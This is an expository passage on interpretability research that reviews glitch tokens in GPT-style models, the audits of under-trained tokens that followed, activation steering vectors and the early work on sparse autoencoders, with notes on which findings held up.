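Larger networks lose most of the advantages described above. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest sequence for which they could run every input. A fifth number would have raised the total from 16.8 million sequences to more than a billion. Their method also needs a formal definition of success, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has written one for an honest or harmless answer. The networks in their study also had no neuron layers, and Yip and colleagues needed a whole paper to explain one such layer on a task that many people thought they understood.

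In a review of his own 2022 post, Nanda said that by choosing grokking he had half accidentally picked a problem where interpretability was unusually easy, with a small model and a clean algorithmic task. Real models, he said, are far more complicated. He considers the algorithm itself overrated and saw the main contribution as proof that a trained network can be reverse-engineered, which one well-checked example is enough to support.

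## Glitch tokens: from a February 2023 post to tokenizer audits

A large language model's vocabulary is small enough to test in full, unlike the set of possible prompts. OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. On 5 February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that more than a hundred of these tokens made the models misbehave. When they asked a model to repeat one, it might reply that it couldn't hear them, write an unrelated word or produce an insult. People online soon called these strings glitch tokens.

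Rumbelow and Watkins did the work in about two months at SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Other people wrote the academic papers that followed. The best known, by two researchers at the AI company Cohere, turned the finding into a method for checking any model whose weights are public.

### How Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens

They found the glitch tokens while developing a way to search for the prompt that makes a chosen output most likely. (A commenter pointed out that a 2019 paper had described similar attacks.) The search moves through the space of token embeddings, so they wanted to know how that space was organised. They used k-means, which groups nearby points and calculates a centre for each group. Most groups contained related words, but the token nearest to a centre was often a string unrelated to the group. The same few strings kept turning up, such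 as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". The space at the start of the first two is part of the token.

They first guessed, wrongly, that these embeddings were the ones closest to zero. They then found that many were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the average, while the mean distance for all tokens is 1.00.

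A web search told them little about the strings, so they asked ChatGPT, which gave bewildering answers. They then tested the whole vocabulary:

1. They put each token into a request to repeat it and sent the requests to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so the same request should always get the same reply.
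2. They discarded the tokens that the model repeated correctly, which left a few thousand.
3. They asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50 and compared its replies with the lists. This left 374.
4. They divided the 374 into 241 "merely confused" tokens and 133 "truly weird" ones, and later added a few more to the second group.

The merely confused tokens were mostly word fragments. ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website", for instance. The truly weird ones produced replies like these:

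| Token | Model | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | ChatGPT | "distribute" |
| " TheNitromeFan" | ChatGPT | "182" |
| " DevOnline" | davinci-instruct-beta | "dog" |
| "StreamerBot" | davinci-instruct-beta | "You're a jerk." |
| " guiActiveUn" | davinci-instruct-beta | "You are a banana." |

The last request produced "You are not a robot" about as often, even at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the model gave several replies almost equal probability, so that rounding errors decided which one appeared. A commenter replied that OpenAI's models also varied slightly on ordinary prompts, so the glitch tokens may only have made a general fault easier to see.

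The strangest replies, including the insults, came mainly from one model, but the failure to repeat glitch tokens was more general. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, posted the next day, tested GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-2 with prompts that first showed three examples of successful repetition. It compared 85 glitch tokens with 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings. All three models did noticeably worse on the glitch tokens, GPT-2 XL by the smallest margin. Unfamiliar spelling alone cannot explain the drop, because the models repeated the nonsense strings more reliably. In more open-ended tests, these models mostly gave bland evasions, though GPT-2 XL occasionally produced an outburst.

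An exchange in the comments showed that the token caused the failure, not its letters. ChatGPT failed to repeat "rawdownload" when the word was in quotation marks but succeeded when it wasn't. When a quotation mark comes directly before the word, the tokenizer reads it as the single token "rawdownload". When a space comes before it, the tokenizer produces two ordinary tokens, " raw" and "download".

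Other forum users found a practical use for the tokens within days. OpenAI did not always say which base model it had used to make an instruction-following model. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* describes how one user matched several of these models to their base models, because both versions tended to fail on the tokens in the same way. That user had already mentioned the idea in a Twitter exchange from 2 February, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023). In the same exchange, someone else invited readers to try getting GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". That token was therefore circulating a few days before the post, though Rumbelow and Watkins had found their set in mid-January.

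### The first explanation and the origins of the strings

Rumbelow and Watkins separated their observations from what they called a "possible, partial explanation". They suggested that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from web text that included online shops, Reddit threads and game logs, and then trained the models on more carefully selected text. The models would rarely or never have seen some of the tokens in training and would not have learned how to respond to them. They admitted that they had no good argument for why this should put the embeddings near the average.

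One reader did not see why the finding had drawn so much attention and passed on a colleague's view that it was an example of hubness, in which a few points in a high-dimensional space become the nearest neighbours of many others. Music researchers had seen the same effect when one Joni Mitchell recording kept appearing in their search results. Hubness may explain why the same strings appeared near so many cluster centres, but not why a model fails to repeat them.

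The strings' origins gave better clues. A commenter found " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and several others in a list of usernames on the code-sharing site GitHub. The usernames belonged to members of a Reddit group who count upwards one post at a time. The group had reached nearly five million after almost a decade, according to *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023). One member, davidjl123, had made 163,477 of the posts, which is apparently why " davidjl" became a token.

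*SolidGoldMagikarp III*, posted on 14 February, traced most of the remaining tokens to their sources. Ten came from files for Kerbal Space Program, a space-flight game, and others came from Minecraft logs or the code behind a web page selling a dress. A large group came from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. Three of these were nested pieces of the Japanese for "thirty-one". A reader explained that the game had featured a dungeon sponsored by the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins, with puns on its 31 flavours.

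Some of the post's explanations of where tokens came from were guesses. It attributed "natureconservancy" to a Canadian charity and reported no source for "assetsadobe". In September 2024, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* noted that the two have nearly adjacent numbers in the vocabulary, and showed that both occur in image addresses from nature.org, the website of the charity's American counterpart.

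These origins show how the strings could have entered the vocabulary, but not whether they were missing from the training data, which OpenAI had not released. For *Glitch Token Catalog*, a forum user counted how many of 20,610 files in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, contained each token. The rarest tokens overlapped heavily with the list in the third post.

### How a string can earn a token and then vanish

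OpenAI built its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, with byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters, adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose a toy tokenizer starts with the 26 letters and has room for four more tokens. Its training text contains "the" 8 times, "cat" 5 times and, on a page from a counting forum, the username "zyx" 10 times. At each step, the tokenizer merges the most frequent adjacent pair, taking the first one in a tie. The pairs z + y and y + x both occur 10 times, so it adds "zy" first, then "zyx", "th" and "the".

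The developers then train a model on a much larger collection, after removing the counting forum because it is mostly numbers. This collection contains "the" 800 times, "cat" 500 times and "path" 90 times.

| New token | Count when added | Uses in the model's training text |
|---|---|---|
| "zy" | 10 | 0 |
| "zyx" | 10 | 0 |
| "th" | 8 | 90 |
| "the" | 8 | 800 |

The username takes up half of the available places, while "cat" still needs three tokens. Keeping a few of the username's posts would have given the model some training on "zyx" but none on "zy", because the tokenizer always merges "zy" into the longer token. The same thing seems to have happened with " TheNitrome", which is number 42,089 in GPT-2's vocabulary, just before " TheNitromeFan" at 42,090.

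The token "zyx" still has an embedding, which starts as random numbers. The model learns a token's embedding only from inputs that contain the token, so this one stays untrained. If weight decay shrinks it by 0.1% at each update, it falls to about 0.7% of its original length after 5,000 updates. Without weight decay, it doesn't change. In either case, when a user types "zyx", the later layers receive a vector they were never trained to handle.

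On the output side, the model chooses the next token by comparing the final residual stream with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. Training raises the score of the correct token and lowers the others. Because "zyx" is never the correct token, every update lowers its score, and the model learns not to write it.

A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* explained most of this and added that GPT-2 uses tied embeddings, meaning that one table of vectors serves for both input and output. Only the output side then adjusts an unused token's vector. The commenter believed that GPT-3 had separate tables, and expected the clustering results to be specific to GPT-2.

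That prediction was only partly right. GPT-J has separate tables, and its glitch tokens are also close to the average. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reported that glitch tokens are close to the average in GPT-2 small but tend to be as far from it as possible in GPT-2 XL, although both models have tied embeddings. The tokens' position depends on how developers trained the model, as the commenter thought, but knowing whether the embeddings are tied is not enough to predict it. Distance from the average is therefore an unreliable way to look for glitch tokens in a new model.

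Another forum post, *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023), tested whether some tokens could ever get the highest score. In three million trials with random vectors, 510 tokens never did, including 85 of the 133 truly weird ones. With random embeddings in place of the real ones, every token got the highest score at least 16 times. The 510 tokens probably have vectors that lie inside the cloud formed by the others. Because the score is a dot product, such a token always scores lower than some token farther out. This could explain why models fail to write many of the glitch tokens, but it doesn't account for the other 48 or explain how the embeddings ended up inside the cloud.

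### Fishing for Magikarp

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) replaced the forum's token-by-token exploration with a standard procedure. The paper appeared at EMNLP 2024, a major conference on language processing, and received an Outstanding Paper Award. It cites the first and third SolidGoldMagikarp posts and a later post in which Martin Fell searched for glitch tokens in newer OpenAI models.

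Land and Bartolo preferred the term "under-trained token", which describes the cause rather than the symptom. They used "untrained" only when they had clear evidence that a token never appeared in the model's training data.

Tokenizer analysis converts each token to text and then runs the text back through the tokenizer. If a different token comes out, the original is unreachable, meaning no ordinary text can produce it. The analysis sets these tokens aside, along with tokens that contain only part of a character, because neither kind works in an automatically written prompt. This step finds errors without running the model. In Cohere's Command R models, it found more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens that had been added manually.

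Land and Bartolo then rank the remaining tokens by how under-trained their vectors look. For models with separate input and output embeddings, they use the length of the input embedding, which should be close to zero for an under-trained token if weight decay has been shrinking it. Rumbelow and Watkins had rejected much the same idea, apparently after checking it on GPT-2, where tied embeddings prevent it from working.

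For models with tied embeddings, Land and Bartolo look at direction. The output vectors of unused tokens all receive similar updates, so they should end up pointing roughly the same way. The researchers take n tokens that they know are unused, such as placeholders, and average their output vectors e₁ to eₙ:

u = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

They then calculate the cosine distance between u and each token's vector e:

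distance = 1 − (e·u) / (|e| |u|)

For example, if two unused tokens have the vectors (−2, 1) and (−4, 3), then u is (−3, 2). A token at (−6, 4) points in the same direction, so its distance is 0 and it is a strong suspect. A token at (2, 3) is at right angles to u, so its distance is 1.

Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts that make repetition easy. One gives many identical examples of a device copying its input. Another asks what the token's string means, after a sample answer that begins by repeating the string it was asked about. The third repeats the token over and over. If the model gives the token a probability below 1% on all three prompts, they count it as confirmed.

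They applied the method to 24 models, tested about 47,000 candidate tokens, and confirmed about 11,200, with some in every model. Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary, but two Qwen models and the smaller of two Gemma models accounted for about two-thirds of the total.

### How well the indicators predicted failures

The best test used OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose public training data let Land and Bartolo compare their indicators with how often each token had appeared in training. The two matched closely for both common and rare tokens. This match is much stronger evidence for the forum's explanation than the origins of the strings, because it is based on what the model saw in training.

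They also ran the verification prompts on all 49,575 eligible OLMo tokens to see what they would have missed by testing only the indicator's top 2%. Of the 191 tokens that failed, 175 were among the 993 in the top 2%, so testing only that group would have found about 92% of the failures. About 18% of the tokens in that group failed, compared with about 0.03% of the rest.

Several models in the study share a tokenizer but were trained on different text, which allows another check. If the explanation is right, a model should have more of these tokens when its training data differs from the text used to build its tokenizer.

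| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 | 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | 10 | 993 |
| OLMo | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 993 |

(The OLMo figure ranges from 175 to 179, depending on the indicator.) GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile dataset, and the model has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo reused that tokenizer but trained on other data, and it has almost 18 times as many. This is not a controlled comparison, because the models also differ in size and in how their developers applied weight decay, but the pattern fits the explanation. So does the result for " SolidGoldMagikarp", which was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

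Land and Bartolo could also examine the text used to build the tokenizer of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code. Several of its longest under-trained tokens came from a single document that repeated a run of dummy Latin text to show how long a variable name can be in Java, so one file can be enough to put a string in the vocabulary.

For models with tied embeddings, the method works only if someone supplies the known unused tokens. The length of the input embedding is uninformative if the developers applied no weight decay, as with the first version of OLMo. All 24 models use byte-pair encoding, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of tokenizer. Verification can also mislead, because it measures only whether the model will output a token. In a model called Jamba, the start-of-text marker clearly appeared in training, but the model gave it a probability of about one in 100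 million, presumably because it only ever received the marker as input.

The audits led to repairs. Land and Bartolo reported a fault in how the tokenizer for Google's Gemma handled web page tags, and the Gemma team fixed it. Land and Bartolo also traced some odd flag tokens to a widely available program for processing Wikipedia pages, and its maintainers released a correction.

For models with private weights, they could test only candidate tokens chosen in other ways. They put the tokens in a list of supposed passwords and asked the model to reformat the list without changing the passwords. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o got many of the tokens wrong. Claude 2.1 got some wrong, but none of the candidates they tried caused errors in Claude 3, which probably has a different tokenizer.

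### Other detection work in 2024

A 2024 paper by software-engineering researchers classified glitch tokens by form, such as several words run together ("ByPrimaryKey" in GPT-4) or a name with extra letters (" davidjl"), and by how models responded to them. When the researchers asked one model to repeat "PsyNetMessage", it produced "volunte", a fragment that Rumbelow and Watkins had also seen in many of GPT-3's replies. One reason the researchers gave for finding the tokens before users do is that they can trigger insulting replies.

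*AnomaLLMy* (2024), a preprint that builds on that classification, automated the search for glitch tokens in GPT-4. The public could not fine-tune GPT-4 at the time, so *AnomaLLMy* also proposed ways to work around the gaps in GPT-4's training without changing the model.

The paper's summary of earlier work credits Rumbelow and Watkins with finding anomalous tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 by clustering, because the tokens are close to the average embedding. This simplifies the forum work. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's embeddings, so Rumbelow and Watkins had to find that model's failures by prompting. The summary also omits the correction in their second post, a day later, which reported that the pattern reversed in GPT-2 XL.

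### What stayed on the forum

LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* page lists 15 posts, three of which have " petertodd" in the title. The token almost certainly comes from the username of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat it, the model once replied by spelling out, letter by letter, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. Watkins later collected GPT-3's stories, poems and word associations for " petertodd" and for " Leilan", the name of a Puzzle & Dragons character. The model often swapped the two names, and its output tended to involve gods and goddesses.

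Land and Bartolo do not cite the " petertodd" posts and do not say why. The most likely reason is that their paper is about finding under-trained tokens, and the stories a model writes about one token do not help with that.

The stories are also weak evidence about the tokens. In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a reader gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state and objectives, and asked for a sentence in that language. The reply was about a powerful being spreading its code across the universe. Another reader suggested replacing the glitch tokens with random strings or ordinary tokens. The first reader instead ran the prompt with no tokens at all and got a sentence about a sentient being striving to reach its highest potential, so much of the drama had come from the wording of the prompt. This does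 not explain every " petertodd" result, since many of those prompts were more neutral, but a paper about them would have needed similar controls.

Researchers also had little time to study the original failures. ChatGPT stopped showing them on 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, apparently because OpenAI had patched it. Watkins kept studying glitch tokens in the older GPT-3 models until January 2024, when he published a post subtitled "The final days of open GPT-3 research".

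### The verdict in October 2026

The basic effect has held up well. Land and Bartolo, who were not involved in the original work, found that every model they examined had tokens it failed to repeat. The more spectacular replies are harder to judge because they came mostly from davinci-instruct-beta, which outsiders can no longer use. Readers reproduced some of them while it was available, but there is no good explanation for why this model in particular responded with insults.

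The explanation has also held up, with much better support than it had in the post. Researchers accept that most glitch tokens are under-trained, and OLMo's public data provides direct evidence. The output vectors of unused tokens share a direction, which is how Land and Bartolo find them in models with tied embeddings. A later review on LessWrong therefore slightly oversimplified the mechanism when it described models as mapping these tokens to "more or less random features", though that may be true of some input embeddings. The idea that glitch tokens are close to the average embedding has not held up as a general rule.

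Rumbelow and Watkins first presented the finding as a failure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, but it applies more widely. Individual tokens, however, go out of date. OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which removed nearly all the old examples and introduced new ones. A commenter on *The "spelling miracle"*, a forum post from July 2023, suggested " ForCanBeConverted" as a replacement. The token " davidjl" survived the change, and in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, the software developer Simon Willison recorded GPT-4 reading it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

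The same LessWrong review said that, as far as its author knew, developers had mostly or entirely removed the phenomenon from contemporary models. That was too optimistic. In January 2025, a forum user went through the 128,000-token vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning model R1, asking the models to output each string and nothing else. Willison noted in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* that the models mistook " Nameeee" sometimes for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. Evidence on the leading models of 2026 is thin, and most of them have private weights, so outsiders cannot calculate the indicators. Developers can run the whole audit before release, and those who reuse another model's tokenizer have the most reason to do so.

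## Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders: forum results that held up in part

Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders are methods, unlike the modular-addition circuit and glitch tokens, which are facts about particular networks. Researchers therefore also ask whether these methods work better than the alternatives. Both did what their first forum posts described, but later tests showed that they were less dependable than early users had hoped and that simpler techniques often did the same jobs better.

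### Steering GPT-2 XL

In May 2023, Alex Turner and several colleagues posted a method on the Alignment Forum for changing what a language model writes without retraining it or editing the user's prompt. They tested it on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a 1,600-dimensional residual stream. Given the words "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the method applied, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

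The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the word "Love" and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer, in this case layer 6.
2. Do the same for "Hate" and subtract the second recording from the first. The difference is the steering vector.
3. Multiply the steering vector by a coefficient, in this case 5.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the scaled vector to the stream just before layer 6, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

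The new stream is h + c(h₊ − h₋), where h comes from the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ come from the two contrasting prompts, and c is the coefficient.

Steering is roughly the reverse of ablation. In the earlier toy model, a token from a casual message ended at (2, −1.5), and its component along the formality direction (0.6, 0.8) was 0. Adding 4 × (0.6, 0.8) moves it to (4.4, 1.7), where the component is 4, the usual value for formal writing. If later layers read formality from that direction, the text should become more formal.

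Other researchers had already steered language models by adding vectors, but they found each vector by optimisation, adjusting it repeatedly until it worked. Turner and his colleagues needed only two short prompts, and subtracted one prompt's vector from the other's. The subtraction was important because adding the "Love" vector alone, even with a coefficient of 10, produced rather unloving text.

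### How the post tested the method

Turner and his colleagues said they had picked the best of three completions for many of their examples. They also published failures. They searched for an hour without finding a vector that made the model write in French, and they could not get the model to follow a conditional instruction, such as shouting a phrase after every mention of a goose. "Anger" minus "Calm" worked well, but the same words in lower case did almost nothing, even though the lower-case vector was large enough to have an effect.

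For a more systematic test, they made a vector from the word "weddings" and a blank space. They then measured the model's perplexity on sentences about the wedding industry and the shipping industry. Lower perplexity means the model predicts a text better. Adding the vector at any of layers 10 to 17 lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences without raising it on the shipping ones. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to damage the model. They conceded that the larger coefficients used in some of the post's demonstrations had probably done some harm.

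The post also tested two rival explanations for the steering effect. A random vector as large as "Anger" minus "Calm" made no visible difference to the text, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance of this size changes what a model writes. Two other results suggest that the steering vector doesn't act like an extra word in the prompt. Adding the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 hardly made the text angry, and putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence raised perplexity on the shipping text, which the steering vector had not done.

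These results are good evidence against both alternatives. They provide little evidence about whether steering beats prompting, since someone who wanted text about weddings would normally write an instruction rather than just put the word in front of a sentence. The post acknowledged this limitation and did not test a well-written instruction.

Turner and his colleagues concluded that GPT-2 XL represents concepts such as anger as directions and that these directions mean much the same thing across many prompts. They hoped developers might one day adjust a model's values by adding a "be nice" vector, but acknowledged that the method might only ever produce "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications".

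### A retitled preprint and a withdrawn claim

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues released the preprint, *Activation Addition*, in August 2023. The forum announcement, *ActAdd Steering Language Models without Optimization*, described it as a full write-up of the GPT-2 work with "a few systematic tests" added. One test measured how much time steering adds when the model runs.

By October 2024 the preprint had a new title, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, and experiments on newer models. It tested the wedding vector on sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings, and again found that it improved predictions on the relevant text. Adding the vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. The preprint also claimed state-of-the-art results in making text less toxic and in turning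 negative film reviews positive.

The version prepared for ICLR 2025 drops that claim. Its abstract says that the method "does not achieve SOTA" (state of the art). It also adds "sometimes" to the October abstract's claim that steering preserves performance on unrelated tasks. The new results below are for Llama 3 models with about eight billion parameters. Lower scores are better for toxicity and for disfluency, a measure of how unnatural the text is. The strongest competing method, language model arithmetic, combines the outputs of several models and here also used a classifier.

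| Measure | No steering | Activation addition | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on a standard set of prompts | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| Toxicity on the /pol/ dataset | 0.323 | 0.305 | 0.205 |
| Disfluency on the /pol/ dataset | 19.3 | 48.0 | 18.7 |
| Negative reviews continued positively | 20% | 35% | 46% |

Steering cut toxicity by about 20% on the standard prompts but by only 6% on /pol/, where it also made the text far less natural. Turner and colleagues explained that stronger methods had appeared since their first comparison, and that results on the second dataset showed their method did not reliably outperform the others. ICLR's reviewers may have asked for these comparisons, but the paper's text alone doesn't establish that.

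Gavin Leech, a co-author, still lists the work on his website as a preprint, so the original method seems to have passed peer review only through a successor.

### Averaging over many pairs

Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, described the successor, contrastive activation addition, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. The paper appeared at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Bangkok in August 2024. Rimsky now publishes as Nina Panickssery, so later papers often cite the work under that name.

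A single pair of prompts can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the intended concept. Rimsky and colleagues instead averaged the differences in the model's activations over many pairs of examples. In each pair, one example showed a behaviour and the other its opposite, such as a factual answer and an invented one. If three pairs differ by (3, 2), (3, −1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), which keeps what the pairs have in common and cancels the rest. Later work on refusal uses a closely related calculation.

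Rimsky and colleagues tested steering on Llama 2 Chat, a model trained for conversation. They added a vector at every token after the user's prompt, with a positive coefficient to strengthen a behaviour or a negative one to weaken it. Their tests included multiple-choice questions about the model's behaviour. They reported that steering changed the answers substantially, added to the effects of fine-tuning and written instructions, and did little damage to the model's abilities.

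### Later tests of reliability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured how steering vectors affect individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (NeurIPS 2024). They found that the effects varied widely. An average increase of 1 in a behaviour's score could, for example, come from an increase of 4 on half of the inputs and a decrease of 2 on the rest. For some behaviours, the score moved in the wrong direction on many inputs. Some vectors also encoded accidental features of the training examples, such as whether the right option was labelled A or B. Vectors often still worked when the prompt was reworded, but for several behaviours they did not.

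Hao and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, an ICLR workshop paper. Steering was reliable only on inputs like those used to make the vector. Using more than about 80 examples brought little improvement, so a larger dataset is unlikely to solve the problem. Steering also worsened overall perplexity, though less in larger models.

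*Steering off Course* (ACL 2025) tested steering on many more models than earlier studies had. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse. The methods tested were related to activation addition but not identical to it, so the results are indirect evidence about the 2023 post. They do show that developing a steering method on a handful of models can be misleading.

These papers leave open whether developers should use steering at all. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in January 2025 and presented at ICML that year, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Prompting worked best for making the model write about a chosen concept, followed by fine-tuning. Averaged differences did well at a separate task, detecting whether a concept was present in a text.

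In the ICLR 2025 paper's film review test, activation addition changed the sentiment more often than a prompt did (35% against 25% for negative reviews), the opposite of the AxBench result. But the steered text was much less fluent, and the comparison depends on how good the prompt is. AxBench covered far more concepts, so it is the better guide to ordinary use.

The basic effect of the 2023 post has held up. Kenneth Li, who had led the first Othello-GPT study, and his colleagues independently developed a similar method and used it to make a model's answers more truthful. The post's explanation has held up only in a weaker form. Many concepts have a direction that influences what a model writes, but one fixed direction describes some behaviours poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for the cause in the geometry of the activations and the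 limits of linear approximations.

The claim that steering works across a wide range of prompts has held up least well. On the evidence so far, a developer who adds a "be nice" vector cannot assume that it will make the model nicer on every prompt, and a written instruction may work better. Steering remains useful for experiments because it needs little data, leaves the weights unchanged and takes little compute.

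### Superposition

Someone who adds a steering vector has to know in advance which concept to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find a model's concepts without specifying them first.

A feature here is any property that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Features are hard to find by looking at individual neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

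Two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are spread evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose each active feature has strength 1. If only the first is active, the components along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active, their vectors add to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These identify the right features but give half their true strengths. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

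Most standard methods for finding directions in data find no more directions than the data has dimensions, so they would miss at least one of the three.

### The interim report of December 2022

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed a simple solution in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They called it an interim report that was "not intended to be a polished research product".

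An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. Theirs had one hidden layer, which could be much larger than the input. It turned an activation vector x into a list of strengths c = ReLU(Wx + b), where W and b are learned. It then rebuilt the vector as Dc, a sum of directions from a learned dictionary D, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimised this loss:

L = (1/h)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J)Σ|cⱼ|

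Here h is the number of dimensions and J is the number of directions in the dictionary. The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second term penalizes the strengths, which pushes the autoencoder to use few directions at a time. α sets the balance between the two terms.

A low loss does not prove that the dictionary contains the right directions, so Sharkey and colleagues tested this with artificial activations built from known directions. They picked 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and formed each data point by adding about five of them with random strengths. Some directions appeared more often than others.

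They scored a dictionary by finding the learned direction closest to each true one and averaging the similarities, where 1 is a perfect match. With α between about 0.03 and 0.3, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost perfectly, even with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised them, because they had thought the autoencoder might find a different set of directions that rebuilt the data equally well.

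The true feature directions in real activations are unknown, so a dictionary has to be checked indirectly. One check is to train two dictionaries separately and compare them, since two that had both found the true directions would match, while wrong ones would probably differ. On activations from a small six-layer language model, the similarity score between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4. The other checks also gave results unlike those from the artificial data. Sharkey and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether they had found the model's features.

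They nevertheless mentioned "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream. Sharkey later regretted giving the figure because many people had read too much into it despite the warnings. He suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained enough.

### Comments, replications and the conference paper

Readers quickly found a weakness in the loss. The penalty is divided by J, so doubling the dictionary size halves the penalty for using each direction. Sharkey and colleagues had reported, as a complication, that larger dictionaries needed a larger α. One commenter could not see why, unless there was a bug or an odd choice such as dividing by the number of dimensions. This guess was close. The reply confirmed the division by J, which the post's formula had left out, and defended it as practical. In a later retrospective, Sharkey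 called the choice "pretty silly" and recalled that Logan Smith had identified the problem while working on the conference paper.

Another reader showed with a small example that the penalty distorts the result. Suppose there is one feature with strength 2, and the loss is the squared error plus the estimated strength. An exact estimate gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2. An estimate of 1.5 gives 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, which is lower, so the autoencoder learns to underestimate.

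In April 2023, Conjecture's researchers posted slides titled *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, with more promising results on very small language models. About a month later, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reported a successful replication of the artificial-data test. The replicators published their code because the original was proprietary. They said that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and the researcher Adam Shai had also replicated the test.

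*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* grew out of this work, with Sharkey as supervisor. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues posted it as a preprint in September 2023 and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that year. ICLR accepted it for 2024, and the proceedings list the same team as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

In the paper, Cunningham and colleagues changed the main question to whether people could understand the directions, since nobody could check them against a true list. They used automated scoring, in which a language model describes when a direction is active and then tries to predict its activity from that description. Directions from the autoencoder scored higher on average than neurons or directions from other methods. The autoencoder's directions also picked out the parts of the activations responsible for a chosen task more precisely,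 and changing a few of these directions had predictable effects on what the model wrote.

An Anthropic researcher wrote in the comments in 2022 that the company was doing "very similar things", and in October 2023 Anthropic published a detailed study on its own website. The company used eight billion data points to break down the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into dictionaries of up to about 131,000 directions. It acknowledged the interim reports as independent work. Two teams reached similar results within weeks of each other, which is stronger support than either result alone.

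Sharkey estimated that the post had brought the research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. He thought the two parallel projects partly justified Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results".

### Whether the features are the model's own

A model does not necessarily use a direction that people can describe. Sharkey himself wrote that the autoencoders probably do not learn the features that matter most to the network's computation.

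Othello-GPT offers an unusually clear check on sparse autoencoders, because linear probes had already shown that the network keeps track of the board. A forum post in March 2024 reported that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 features describing the board. Most tasks have no such list of known features, so in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (ICLR 2025), Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposed building a second dictionary from the concepts known to matter to a particular task and comparing sparse autoencoders against it.

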